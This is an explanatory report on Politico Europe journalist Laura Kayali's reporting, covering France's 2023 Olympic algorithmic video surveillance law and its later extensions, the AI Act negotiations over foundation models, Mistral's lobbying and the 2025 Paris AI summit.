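# Laura Kayali's reporting on French and EU AI policy

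## Who is Laura Kayali, and what has she covered?

Laura Kayali is a defence correspondent in the Paris office of Politico Europe, the European edition of the American news organisation Politico. She previously covered technology policy for eight years, mostly in Brussels. Her known reporting on artificial intelligence all dates from that period and consists of a series of 2023 articles about AI-assisted cameras for the Paris Olympics. Those eight years overlapped with the drafting of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and with France's push for its own AI companies. How much of that she covered is harder to establish, partly because the public record of her career has gaps and partly because of the kind of outlet she works for.

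### From Brussels to Paris

Kayali first worked at Politico from September to December 2015, the year its European edition launched, contributing to *Morning Tech*, a daily technology newsletter for paying subscribers. She later joined Contexte, a French subscription publication that follows lawmaking in Paris and Brussels, and had worked there for about two and a half years when Politico Europe hired her back. These dates come from *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018), a notice on a trade site about business journalism. Her new job, covering technology across the continent, began on 5 November 2018. Roush also reports that she has a master's degree in public and institutional communication from CELSA, the Sorbonne's communication school, and a degree in international economics from EMLYON Business School.

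The fullest account of Kayali's work after 2018 is *Laura Kayali*, a 2025 speaker profile from the Warsaw Security Forum, an annual security conference in Poland. According to the profile, she covered technology policy for eight years, five of them in Brussels, and her subjects included platforms, privacy and competition. In Brussels at that time, "platforms" meant the rules for social networks, search engines and online marketplaces, and "competition" largely meant antitrust cases against American technology companies. The list of subjects is open-ended and does not mention artificial intelligence.

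Kayali now covers French defence policy, the armed forces and weapons programmes, and France's role in NATO and EU defence. *We told you so*, one of her recent articles, is about the French far right's response to the failure of a joint European fighter jet. In it, Jordan Bardella, the leader of the National Rally, accepts that France will need industrial partnerships for some weapons, and mentions deep-strike capabilities and air defence.

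### When she changed beats

Neither Roush nor the Warsaw Security Forum dates her move to Paris or her switch to defence, and no announcement of either has turned up. Her latest traceable technology article is from July 2023. By June 2025 *Laura Kayali*, her entry in the journalist directory Reporters.io, described her as a defence correspondent in Paris with past experience in technology. She probably switched to defence between those dates.

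One article makes the early end of that range less clear. On 27 July 2023 Kayali (2023) reported on the military coup in Niger, where France reportedly had about 1,500 soldiers, and on what losing an ally there could mean for Paris and Washington. A defence correspondent would write that story, but so would any reporter on duty in late July, so it is weak evidence of a new beat. Its Paris dateline makes it likely that she had moved by then.

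The round numbers in the Warsaw profile allow a closer guess. When she rejoined Politico in November 2018, she had reported on technology in Brussels for at most about two years and ten months. That counts up to four months on *Morning Tech* and two and a half years at Contexte, assuming she covered technology there throughout. A total of five years in Brussels would then end around the start of 2021, and a total of eight years on the subject around the start of 2024. Both dates would be later if she covered other subjects for part of her time at Contexte, and earlier if she had covered technology before 2015. Because "five" and "eight" are also round figures, the dates could easily be off by half a year either way.

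The guess for Paris fits what Politico was doing in France. According to Les Rencontres Économiques, an annual economics conference in Aix-en-Provence, the editor Marion Solletty led the launch of the newsletter *Paris Playbook* in 2021 and then built up paid subscription services for the French market. This expansion gave Politico a reason to want a technology reporter in Paris, but only the timing links it to Kayali's move.

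The date Kayali changed beats matters because of two events. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in the AI Act for foundation models, the large general models that underlie chatbots. In February 2025, Paris hosted an international summit on AI. If she changed beats around the start of 2024, the AI Act dispute fell in her last months as a technology reporter, and the summit took place about a year after she left the subject. If she changed in the autumn of 2023, both events came after she had left the technology beat.

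Kayali was not the only Politico reporter covering technology while she was on that beat. According to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Océane Herrero* (2025), Herrero has covered artificial intelligence, platform regulation and start-ups for Politico in Paris since 2023. Herrero may not have covered AI at the start of that year, since in 2023 Les Rencontres Économiques introduced her as a reporter on *Paris Influence*, another Politico newsletter, and did not mention AI. But by late 2023, Politico could plausibly have assigned a story about French AI policy to either reporter.

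Kayali's move to the defence beat makes it less likely that she covered the summit's main business, but doesn't rule it out. As a defence correspondent, she could also easily have had reason to attend the talks on military AI that the French Ministry of Defence organised alongside the summit, on 10 February at the École Militaire in Paris.

### Politico Europe and its paywall

Politico Europe began as a joint venture between Politico, founded in the United States in 2007, and the German publisher Axel Springer. In August 2021 Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico, including the half of the European edition it did not already own, for about $1 billion, and it remains the owner. The European edition is based in Brussels, with offices in London, Berlin, Warsaw, Paris and Frankfurt, and most of its articles cover the daily business of the EU institutions.

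Anyone can read the articles on Politico Europe's main site. Its paid service, Politico Pro, is for people who work on policy, such as lobbyists, officials and company lawyers, and supplies newsletters and news by field, including technology, energy, health, trade and financial services. In 2018 a subscription started at 7,000 euros a year and could run to the high tens of thousands, and subscriptions brought in nearly half of Politico Europe's revenue. Subscribers pay for detail that a general reader would skip, such as a leaked draft or a changed clause in a compromise text. One would expect to find close coverage of the AI Act negotiations behind that paywall.

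Much of Kayali's technology reporting was for paying subscribers, so others who search for her name will find only part of it. *Morning Tech* was a Pro newsletter, and Contexte also sells to subscribers. Newsletter bylines are also a less reliable guide to who wrote what, since one or two names at the top can appear above items from several reporters.

Some of her articles can be found through other organisations. The French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), a think tank in Paris, lists press coverage that features its researchers, including the fighter-jet article. The Lemkin Institute, which works on genocide prevention, reposted the Niger article. Such records are good evidence that she wrote those articles but poor evidence about the balance of her work, because they depend on whom she quoted and who kept a copy. The absence of an article by her on the AI Act talks is therefore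 weak evidence that she never wrote one. It doesn't justify assuming that she did, either, because several people wrote Politico's coverage of French AI policy, and working in the same office does not make her the author of an unsigned item or a colleague's story.

### The policy behind the stories

The AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by the harm they could do and places stricter duties on riskier ones. It bans some practices outright, such as "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. High-risk uses include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police assess evidence. A company may sell such a system, but it must first test and document it, manage its risks and make sure that a person can oversee it. A lighter tier requires transparency, so that chatbot users, for example, can know they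 are dealing with a machine. Most software falls outside these tiers and carries few or no new duties. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover much of the AI on Kayali's present beat.

Foundation models fit this scheme badly. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on very broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many uses. The same model can draft a letter or rank job applicants. A law that assigns duties by use clearly covers the ranking tool, but it is less clear how it should treat the underlying model, whose developer may not know what customers will build. One answer is to regulate only the finished applications, but then a small firm at the end of the chain may have to answer for flaws it can neither see nor repair. The other is to put duties on the developer as well. The objection to this is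 the cost, which weighs most on young companies trying to catch up with American ones. The final text took the second course. It requires developers of what it calls "general-purpose AI models" to document them and comply with copyright law, and adds safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

The Olympic cameras used algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses footage, often live, to flag predefined events such as crowd surges or abandoned objects. A typical system detects people, vehicles and bags in each frame, follows them from one frame to the next, and compares the result with a rule. If a bag stays still for some minutes with nobody near it, or if the number of people in an area passes a threshold, the software alerts an operator, who looks at the screen and decides what to do. The software appeals to police because a large city has far more cameras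 than people to watch them.

Facial recognition uses the same footage to establish who a person is. It turns a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and looks for a match among stored templates. The AI Act bans the police from doing this live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. Software that only counts a crowd identifies nobody and falls outside the ban. The distinction is real but not firm. A system that follows a man from camera to camera by his red jacket has singled him out without reading his face, and a city that has installed cameras and computers for video analysis without facial recognition already has much of what it needs to add it. Defenders of this milder technology and civil liberties groups disagree mainly about whether it is acceptable by itself or chiefly a step towards facial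 recognition.

Kayali also covered digital sovereignty, a long-standing French policy aim of relying on domestic or European technology rather than foreign suppliers. *It's not just TikTok* describes how senior members of the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, urged their colleagues to limit their use of foreign apps. The warning covered Chinese-owned TikTok and the American apps WhatsApp, Instagram and Snap, as well as Telegram and Signal. The lawmakers cited Chinese law, which obliges technology companies to hand data to the state, and the American Cloud Act, which lets US authorities seize data on American companies' servers abroad.

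Other governments disagreed. The Dutch, Kayali noted, aimed their measures at apps from countries that run hostile cyber programmes, which spares American apps. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher at IFRI, told her that Washington's complaints about Chinese law awkwardly resemble Europeans' long-standing complaints about American law, but that the United States considers itself a different case because it is an ally and a democracy. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament from a party allied with President Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the warning as the beginning of "a third way, which would be European sovereignty". With AI, the same reasoning extends from apps and data storage to models and the chips and data centres that run them. It is also in tension with strict regulation, since a government that wants a national champion in AI has a motive to keep that company's legal burdens light.

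## What did she report about AI cameras at the Paris Olympics?

Between March and July 2023, Kayali published at least five articles on France's plan to use algorithmic video surveillance around the Paris Games. Four follow the Olympic surveillance law from a National Assembly committee to the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews whether laws are constitutional. The fifth is a long feature about France's attitude to surveillance.

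### Through the National Assembly

The first article, *French surveillance system for Olympics moves forward, despite civil rights campaign*, appeared on 8 March, the day a National Assembly committee approved the government's bill on the Games. The Senate had passed the bill on 31 January. The campaigners included 38 civil society organisations that had signed an open letter asking French lawmakers to reject the plan, according to *France*, a statement by Amnesty International, one of the signatories.

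Their target was Article 7 of the bill, which became Article 10 of the final law, as OLN (2023), a coalition of French digital rights groups, noted in a brief to the Constitutional Council. Scientific American's *Paris Olympics Will Be a Training Ground for AI-Powered Mass Surveillance*, a reprinted essay by a law professor, mistakenly treats Articles 7 and 10 as two separate powers. Article 7 of the enacted law is blank because the Council struck out a provision in the chapter on doping.

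*Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023), the enacted text, let the authorities run algorithms on footage from public security cameras and drones, but only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The permitted area covered the venue and its surroundings, as well as public transport and the roads leading to it. The software could detect "predetermined events" in real time and alert the police, the fire service or transport security staff. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

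The law also ruled out facial recognition, any other biometric identification, any use of biometric data and automated links to other databases of personal information. The privacy regulator, the CNIL, had to give an opinion on the implementing decree, advise the software's developers and check that users obeyed the law. The power to approve individual deployments went instead to the prefect, the state's representative in each department (in Paris, the prefect of police), who could authorise the software for up to a month at a time.

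Parliament did not itself list the events that the software could flag. Breton and Seitlinger, in *Amendement No 271*, asked for a decree reviewed by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to define their precise characteristics, and the Assembly refused. The government settled the list in an ordinary decree on 28 August 2023, after Kayali's series had ended. The trial covered eight kinds of event:

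- a person or vehicle entering a forbidden area
- movement against the normal direction of traffic
- too many people in one place
- a sudden crowd movement
- an abandoned object
- a firearm
- the start of a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

Opponents won one change that mattered later. The committee accepted *Amendement No CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023), which called for the government to publish the official evaluation of the trial online when sending it to parliament.

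Kayali's second article, on 23 March, covered the vote in the full Assembly. Members had filed 770 amendments before the debate began, according to AFP's *French MPs fight over AI-assisted Olympics surveillance* (2023). That figure is for the whole bill, though many of the amendments concerned Article 7. About 40 members of the European Parliament, mostly on the left, had written to their French counterparts, saying that the plan "creates a surveillance precedent never before seen in Europe".

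The Assembly adopted Article 7 that Thursday, but parliament did not finish with the bill until 11 and 12 April. The Record's *France greenlights AI tools for Olympics despite 'dystopian surveillance state' concerns* reported that lawmakers had moved the trial's planned end from June 2025 to the end of 2024. The final law set it at 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics closed.

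### The arguments for and against

The government expected millions of visitors and said the software could detect crowd surges and other dangers early enough for people to respond. "The algorithm does not substitute for human judgement", the sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, told the Assembly. The interior ministry also pointed to a newspaper survey in which large majorities supported the cameras. There was a shortage of staff to watch the footage. SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

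Some supporters went further and argued that such a system could have prevented the 2016 attack in Nice, in which a man drove a lorry into a crowd. An alert helps only if it arrives in time and somebody nearby can act on it, and supporters had little evidence that either would happen. On 10 March *Le Monde* said in the headline of a column by Damien Leloup that AI surveillance "has never proven its worth".

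Noémie Levain of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, pointed instead to the 2022 Champions League final, before which Liverpool supporters were packed into tight spaces outside the Stade de France. She told AFP that people had planned badly where to put barriers and how to direct the crowd, and that no camera would have fixed this. Crowd software may still be useful, but her example shows that detecting a crush is only part of preventing one.

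The two sides also disagreed about what counts as biometric. The government said the software used no biometric data because it identified nobody. Critics said that software cannot recognise a fall or a suspicious movement without analysing bodies, including posture, gait and gestures. An activist from La Quadrature du Net told Piper French that the only real difference from facial recognition was the focus on the body instead of the face (*France Enables AI Surveillance Ahead of 2024 Paris Olympics, Alarming Privacy Activists*, 2023).

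The legal definition supports the government's position, at least for the simpler tasks. French law treats physical or behavioural data as biometric when they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. An alert that somebody has fallen does not do this. Abandoned bags are a harder case, because the system may have to follow a bag's owner through the crowd. Whether this counts as identification depends on how the system is built and what it stores, so a statutory ban cannot settle the question by itself.

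Amnesty International's main political criticism concerned the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. Before the vote, it said the bill "betrays the spirit" of the Act. In *Mass surveillance at 2024 Olympics is an 'all-out assault' on human rights*, published after the vote, Amnesty International UK called the decision a worrying precedent from an influential member state. Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI regulation, accused France of trying to weaken the Act in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, so that it would not conflict with French practice.

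The charge about influence was reasonable, because France was legalising a technology at home while helping to write the European rules for it. The stronger claim, that the French law would be illegal once the Act passed, now looks weaker. The Act's restrictions on live police surveillance concern biometric identification, which the French law excluded. The two would conflict only if the critics were right that tracking bodies is a form of biometric identification.

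### The Constitutional Council's conditions

On 30 March, Kayali reported in *French lawmakers to challenge Olympics surveillance before top court* that left-leaning lawmakers would challenge the measure before the Constitutional Council. They had to wait for the final vote because the Council reviews only bills that parliament has definitively adopted. Panot and Chatelain (2023), who led the France Unbowed and Green groups in the Assembly, submitted the challenge, which the Council registered on 17 April. Sandra Regol, who had co-signed the amendment on publishing the evaluation, was among the deputies who brought it.

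The deputies attacked the camera trial on several grounds:

- It would last well beyond the Games and cover events unconnected with them.
- Parliament had left the government to define the events, although the constitution required parliament to settle such matters itself.
- Detecting some of those events would inevitably involve biometric data, which the law itself prohibited.
- The trial threatened privacy, free movement and the right to protest, and the software's criteria might discriminate.

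Kayali reported the outcome on 17 May in *Top French court backs AI-powered surveillance cameras for Paris Olympics*. The Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) treated the software as more than another way of watching existing footage, because automated analysis can greatly increase the number and precision of the facts that the authorities extract from the same images. Parliament could allow it to prevent threats to public order, but only with specific safeguards for privacy.

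The judges found enough safeguards in the law. The trial covered only events with particular risks to people, so a risk to property alone did not qualify. The prefect had to give reasons for each authorisation, and anyone affected could ask an administrative court to suspend it urgently. Humans remained in control of the software and of any response. The Council also told the government to have the software look only for incidents it could detect without biometric data. The Council therefore accepted the legal distinction that the critics disputed and left the government to make it work in practice.

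The Council added one binding condition, that a prefect must immediately end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer apply. The law had said that the prefect "may" do so. The Council also said that before making the system permanent, parliament would have to draw lessons from the evaluation, weighing the intrusion on privacy against how well the software prevented harm. The Council could then examine the system's constitutionality again.

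The ruling did not resolve the dispute with Amnesty. The Council does not test French laws against treaties or EU law. It said so when it dismissed a complaint about another article of the same law, which alleged that parliament had ignored the draft European rules on AI.

### Kayali's angle

Kayali's feature of 24 July was headlined *From Napoléon to Macron: How France learned to love Big Brother*. The headline places the cameras in a French tradition that goes back two centuries and suggests that the public has come to like, or at least accept, being watched. The earlier headlines are more neutral, but several present a conflict between a security measure and those trying to stop it.

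In her own posts, she also presents France as the first country in Europe to take this step, and treats surveillance as industrial policy, a way to help French companies compete with American, Israeli and Chinese ones. This account of her angle is based on headlines and posts, not a full reading of the articles. Editors often write headlines, so her posts are probably the better guide to what she thought important.

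Piper French also called France the first EU country to legalise AI video surveillance, but French cities were already using it before the law. Marseille did so in what AFP described as a legal grey area. The law therefore gave the technology a legal basis and set limits on it. CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) explains that a town may not, for instance, use algorithms on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish unless a specific legal text allows it.

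Some evidence also supports the industrial argument. Levain called the bill a "favour to industry" and predicted that French suppliers would use the Games to showcase and test their products. An industry body put the French video surveillance market at 1.7 billion euros in 2022. The companies that later supplied the trial included Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision, all French. The law also allowed some real footage to be used to train the software, for up to twelve months after recording, which is valuable to a developer.

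This doesn't prove that the law was meant to help those companies. Its text gave priority to suppliers that met the national cybersecurity agency's standards and did not mention nationality. But the argument fits the digital sovereignty policy Kayali covered elsewhere, since a large public trial helps domestic suppliers develop.

### What the cameras did at the Games

The Paris police first used the software in March 2024, at a Depeche Mode concert. By then Kayali had probably moved to covering defence, and no article by her about the results has turned up. The trial later covered Taylor Swift concerts, the Cannes Film Festival and football matches as well as the Games. The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

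The evaluation committee, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance depended heavily on what it had to detect. Detection was broadly satisfactory for intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. Results were still uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. The software did very badly at detecting fires and people who had fallen.

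These results weaken the government's 2023 case for the software. Ministers had given unusual crowd movements and abandoned bags as examples of its usefulness, but it detected neither reliably. It was better at detecting when someone crossed a line or walked the wrong way. Those tasks are simpler because an operator can draw the line or set the direction in advance, whereas a dangerous crowd movement can look much like people hurrying for a train.

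The Comité d'évaluation called the software's operational value "limited but real" and found that it had led to very few interventions. The software detected both intrusions and crowd density fairly well but was more useful for intrusions. It also added little where many police officers were already present, so it was less useful during the Olympics, the event that had justified the law. Staff nevertheless had high expectations of it and a good deal of confidence in it.

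The committee had difficulty measuring how many events the software missed. Evaluators can count false alerts by checking each one, but counting misses requires someone to watch the same footage and record every event. The committee also had little time, and most of its evidence concerned one supplier, Wintics. Performance varied with how well the operators and the supplier had adjusted each camera, so a poor result might reflect a poor set-up as much as the limits of the technology.

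The committee was more favourable to the government on civil liberties. It concluded that the trial, as it then stood, did not infringe public freedoms in its design or use, but that the public had received too little information. This finding covers a tightly limited trial, so it is only weak evidence about a broader system. The committee left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

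A Senate report called the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and leaned towards a longer trial. A National Assembly report called the software interesting but thought it too early to judge. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026), an article in a civil liberties journal, stressed instead that, according to both parliamentarians and the evaluators, the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

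### A trial that kept growing

Politicians had begun talking about going further before the evaluation was ready. In October 2024 the new prime minister, Michel Barnier, promised to "generalize the methods" tried out at the Games. He did not mention the cameras in that sentence, but Jacobin's *France Wants to Make Olympics-Style Surveillance Permanent* took it to include them.

Parliament first tried to prolong the trial through an amendment to a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the Council. The judges did not rule on whether the cameras worked. By then, the trial's original end date had passed.

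The next attempt succeeded when Article 35 of a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the trial to 2027. The Socialist group's *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the article, but the Assembly's law committee rejected the amendment. The Senate adopted the final text on 5 February 2026.

Within months parliament had gone further in a general law on public order and security known as RIPOST. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) sets out what its Article 50 changes:

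| | Olympic surveillance law, 2023 | RIPOST law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | 31 March 2025 | 2030 |
| Where the software may run | Around particular sporting, recreational or cultural events | Also around buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence |
| Longest single authorisation | One month, renewable | Three months, renewable |

The change in where the cameras can be used is probably the most important. Under the Council's 2023 ruling, an authorisation must end when the reason for it does. This happens soon for a concert, but a building may remain at risk for years. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, argues that surveillance around such places could become almost permanent because prefects can keep renewing an authorisation while the threat lasts. Its reading of the rule is plausible, though a court could still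 find a particular renewal disproportionate.

The extensions also lend some support to opponents' 2023 warning that the Games would be used to introduce a lasting measure. Lawmakers who wanted more time had a fair reason, because the first trial was too short to settle much. But that is a better reason for lengthening the trial than for expanding it, particularly since several of the original uses had performed poorly.

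As of September 2026, the interior ministry had not published the list of eligible buildings. It was also unclear which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

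## What is known of her coverage of Mistral, the AI Act and the Paris summit?

No source credits Kayali with an article on the AI Act negotiations, the French AI company Mistral, President Macron's AI strategy or the Paris summit of February 2025. Searches for her name alongside these subjects returned only pages that cite or discuss Politico's articles, and such pages often credit Politico without naming the reporter. Anything she wrote for subscribers would be even harder to find.

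An April 2023 article about ChatGPT and Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, comes close to these topics and appears to be hers. Techzine's *French Digital Minister* retells a Politico report on the same subject but does not name its author, so only the subject links that report to the article. According to Techzine, Barrot thought that ChatGPT broke EU privacy law but opposed a ban like the one Italy had just imposed. He said France should first master the technology and then make it comply with society's principles.

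The decision on a ban belonged to the privacy regulator, the CNIL, rather than to Barrot. Blocman (2023) reported in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* that on 13 April the CNIL opened a review of five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel. Barrot put French capability first and rules second, and much of what France did about AI over the next three years had the same priorities.

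### The AI Act and foundation models

By June 2023 Barrot was criticising the European Parliament's position on the AI Act. He told Politico that it was "excessive" and came just when Europe urgently needed generative models of its own, according to the trade publication AI Business. AI Business does not name the Politico reporter, and no byline for the interview has turned up elsewhere. It is only a guess that Kayali could have written the story, based on the fact that she was still covering technology.

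Barrot explained his objection in more detail at the Paris technology fair VivaTech on 15 June, the day after Parliament adopted its position. In *Digital Sovereignty*, VivaTech's recording of the panel, he accepted the Act's basic design, with documentation and audits for sensitive uses such as health care or transport, and no special duties for video games. He thought clear liability would make companies more willing to adopt AI and common rules would help start-ups sell across the EU.

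Barrot disliked Parliament's plan to place generative models under the constraints designed for the most sensitive uses, whatever customers then did with them. He overstated the plan a little, because Parliament had written a separate list of duties for foundation models, though it overlapped with the high-risk list. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, document the model and register it. Barrot promised to "push back" when national governments negotiated with Parliament.

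They did so in November. On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Bareis (2023). Parliament and Spain, which was then chairing the Council of the EU, had proposed a tiered system with stricter duties for "high-impact" models. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper with an alternative, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarised:

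- Developers would follow a code of conduct based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed.
- They would publish technical sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies.
- A European body would oversee AI governance and draw up guidelines.
- Authorities could impose penalties only after repeated breaches.

The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to adopt the code, but at first nobody could punish them for breaking it.

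They argued that the risks come from how AI is used, not from the technology itself, so the law should impose duties on risky uses. This argument is reasonable for most ordinary harms.

Regulating AI by use works less well for harms that nobody would declare as a use. A criminal who asks a model for help with malicious code will not register a high-risk application, so the developer may be the only party able to prevent the misuse. Partly for this reason, safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute wanted binding duties on developers. They also noted that only a few companies could afford to train the most powerful models, so strict rules for those models would not apply to most start-ups. The two sides were partly talking about different models, since the governments worried for firms trying to catch up, while the safety groups worried most about the leading firms.

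Parliament's negotiators were angry. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reported that one member had told Politico the three countries' position was "a declaration of war", again without naming the Politico journalist. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had sounded calmer on 15 November, before the joint paper. He told reporters that one way out might be to leave foundation models to a future AI body and later implementing rules, but that he did not want to delegate the matter.

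The three countries' move was less sudden than Fortune (2023) suggested in calling it unexpected, since Agence Europe had reported them distancing themselves from the Spanish approach for some weeks. The timing gave them leverage because negotiators hoped to finish on 6 December, and a long delay would have pushed the bill towards the European elections of June 2024.

The two sides reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Parliament kept binding duties for developers, backed by fines, but the strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This is a crude measure of danger, because a better method can produce a more capable model with less computation, but developers can calculate the figure before release. The models Mistral had released by then were well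 below the threshold.

France and its two allies lost on the main question, because the Act regulates models as well as uses, but they won two concessions. Developers can use a code of practice, backed by the law, as one way to show that they comply, and developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from some of the paperwork. The exemption mattered to Mistral, which had become known for models that anyone could download.

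Macron was not satisfied and said the rules could leave European companies behind American and Chinese ones, according to ANSA (2024). Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, answered that the Act would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty. Neither could show much evidence, because no company had yet had to comply.

The French government kept pressing after the Act became law. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that it wanted the Commission to update the computing threshold before the duties on models began in August 2025. A higher threshold would exempt more models. In the same document, France asked the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant platforms, which mostly affects American companies, to the whole chain of AI suppliers. France therefore wanted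 less regulation that would burden a French challenger and more that would restrain the challenger's large rivals, which fits what Barrot had said at VivaTech about rules opening up monopolised markets.

The part of the AI Act closest to Kayali's known work was its limits on surveillance. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* used internal Council documents to trace France's efforts to loosen those limits, and connected them with the Olympic cameras that Kayali had covered. One dispute was over the national security exception. Vogiatzoglou, an expert quoted in the article, said that under EU case law governments must justify any use of the exception, and that private companies working in national security remain subject to EU law. The documents support Amnesty International's earlier complaint that France was trying to shape the Act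 to suit its own practice. An article by Kayali on the subject would have followed naturally from her Olympic series, but none appears in the sources.

Politico had senior journalists other than Kayali working on the AI Act. In its podcast episode *Artificial intelligence and the EU's attempt to regulate it* (2023), released the day after Parliament adopted its position, the host, Suzanne Lynch, spoke to Aoife White, the technology and competition editor, and Mark Scott, the chief technology correspondent. The episode doesn't show who wrote the articles on France's part in the talks.

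### Mistral's lobbying and the Microsoft deal

Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind and the other two at Meta. The company raised 105 million euros within weeks, before it had released a model. Mensch appeared on stage with Macron at VivaTech. Speaking there the next day, Barrot called the raise the largest first funding round in European history and presented Mistral as proof that French talent was coming home.

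Cédric O, Barrot's predecessor, was treasurer of Macron's first presidential campaign, then an adviser to him, and was the minister responsible for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022. He then joined Mistral as a co-founding adviser and became one of the best-known critics of Parliament's version of the AI Act. In June 2023 he said that it would in practice prohibit European large language models. AI Business quoted the remark but introduced him only as a former minister, without mentioning Mistral. That month he also helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Act would damage the continent's competitiveness.

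Mistral's lobbying seems more likely to have strengthened the French government's November position than to have created it. The company clearly wanted much the same thing as the government, and O's closeness to Macron gave it unusually good access to the people deciding. But Barrot said at VivaTech that national governments had already adopted the preference for regulating uses in December 2022, four months before Mistral existed. Germany and Italy also signed the November paper, and Germany had its own model developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

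The Microsoft deal did more damage to the company's argument. Mistral's supporters had argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies. In February 2024, less than three months after the agreement on the AI Act, Microsoft announced that it would offer Mistral's models through its cloud service and invest 15 million euros in the company. Talks on the partnership had overlapped with the lobbying over the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act in Parliament, complained that the talk of European champions had been a front for American interests.

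Her criticism goes further than the deal supports. The investment was small beside the hundreds of millions Mistral had raised elsewhere, it gave Microsoft no control, and a new company has good reason to sell where business customers already buy their computing. But legislators deciding how much to concede for the sake of European independence would have wanted to know about the talks. The episode also shows how loosely people were using the word "sovereignty", since a French company can own a model that reaches most of its customers through an American cloud.

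A year later, Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that well-funded rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's only plausible competitor to OpenAI and Google. Both sides of the 2023 argument can use this. Defenders of the French position can say that European developers were fragile. Critics can reply that the rivals faltered before the Act's duties on models took effect, so those duties did not stop them, although the prospect of them may have put off some investors.

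No source connects Kayali with Politico's coverage of the lobbying or the Microsoft deal. Peter O'Brien wrote a Politico article about O in May 2022, when O had just left office and Kayali was also covering technology.

### Macron's strategy and the Paris summit

Macron made AI a national priority in 2018, well before ChatGPT, when he promised 1.5 billion euros of public money over about five years, mainly for research and talent. At VivaTech in 2023 he added funding for training, data and computing power. The next day Barrot summarised the approach as "investing massively, regulating smartly". The largest display of this policy was the AI Action Summit, which France hosted with India at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

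On the eve of the summit Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI over the following years. He said this was similar, relative to the size of the country, to Stargate, a plan for up to 500 billion dollars of American data centres that President Trump had presented three weeks earlier. Most of the money was private, and much of it was foreign. The United Arab Emirates had pledged 30 to 50 billion euros for a data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield had pledged 20 billion. These were statements of intent, so the total is a poor guide to how much anyone will eventually build.

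France mainly offered investors electricity. It has a large nuclear fleet and usually exports power, while data centre developers in many other countries wait years for a grid connection. The result for digital sovereignty is mixed, because a data centre in France is subject to French law and can serve French companies, but its owner may be in Abu Dhabi or Toronto and its chips almost certainly come from an American designer.

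Macron also promised simpler rules. He said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world, and that the model for data centres and AI was Notre-Dame cathedral, which France had rebuilt in five years with the help of special procedures. He did not propose repealing the AI Act, but his message was very different from the EU's in December 2023, when its leaders were celebrating the world's first comprehensive AI law.

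The Paris summit focused less on safety than the earlier summits had. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about severe risks from the most advanced models, and at the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The French organisers widened the programme to jobs, culture, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries, and took "safety" out of the title. There was a fair case for this, because many of the governments invited had more immediate concerns than a model that might escape control. But as a result, the summit produced no new commitments on the most serious risks. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity.

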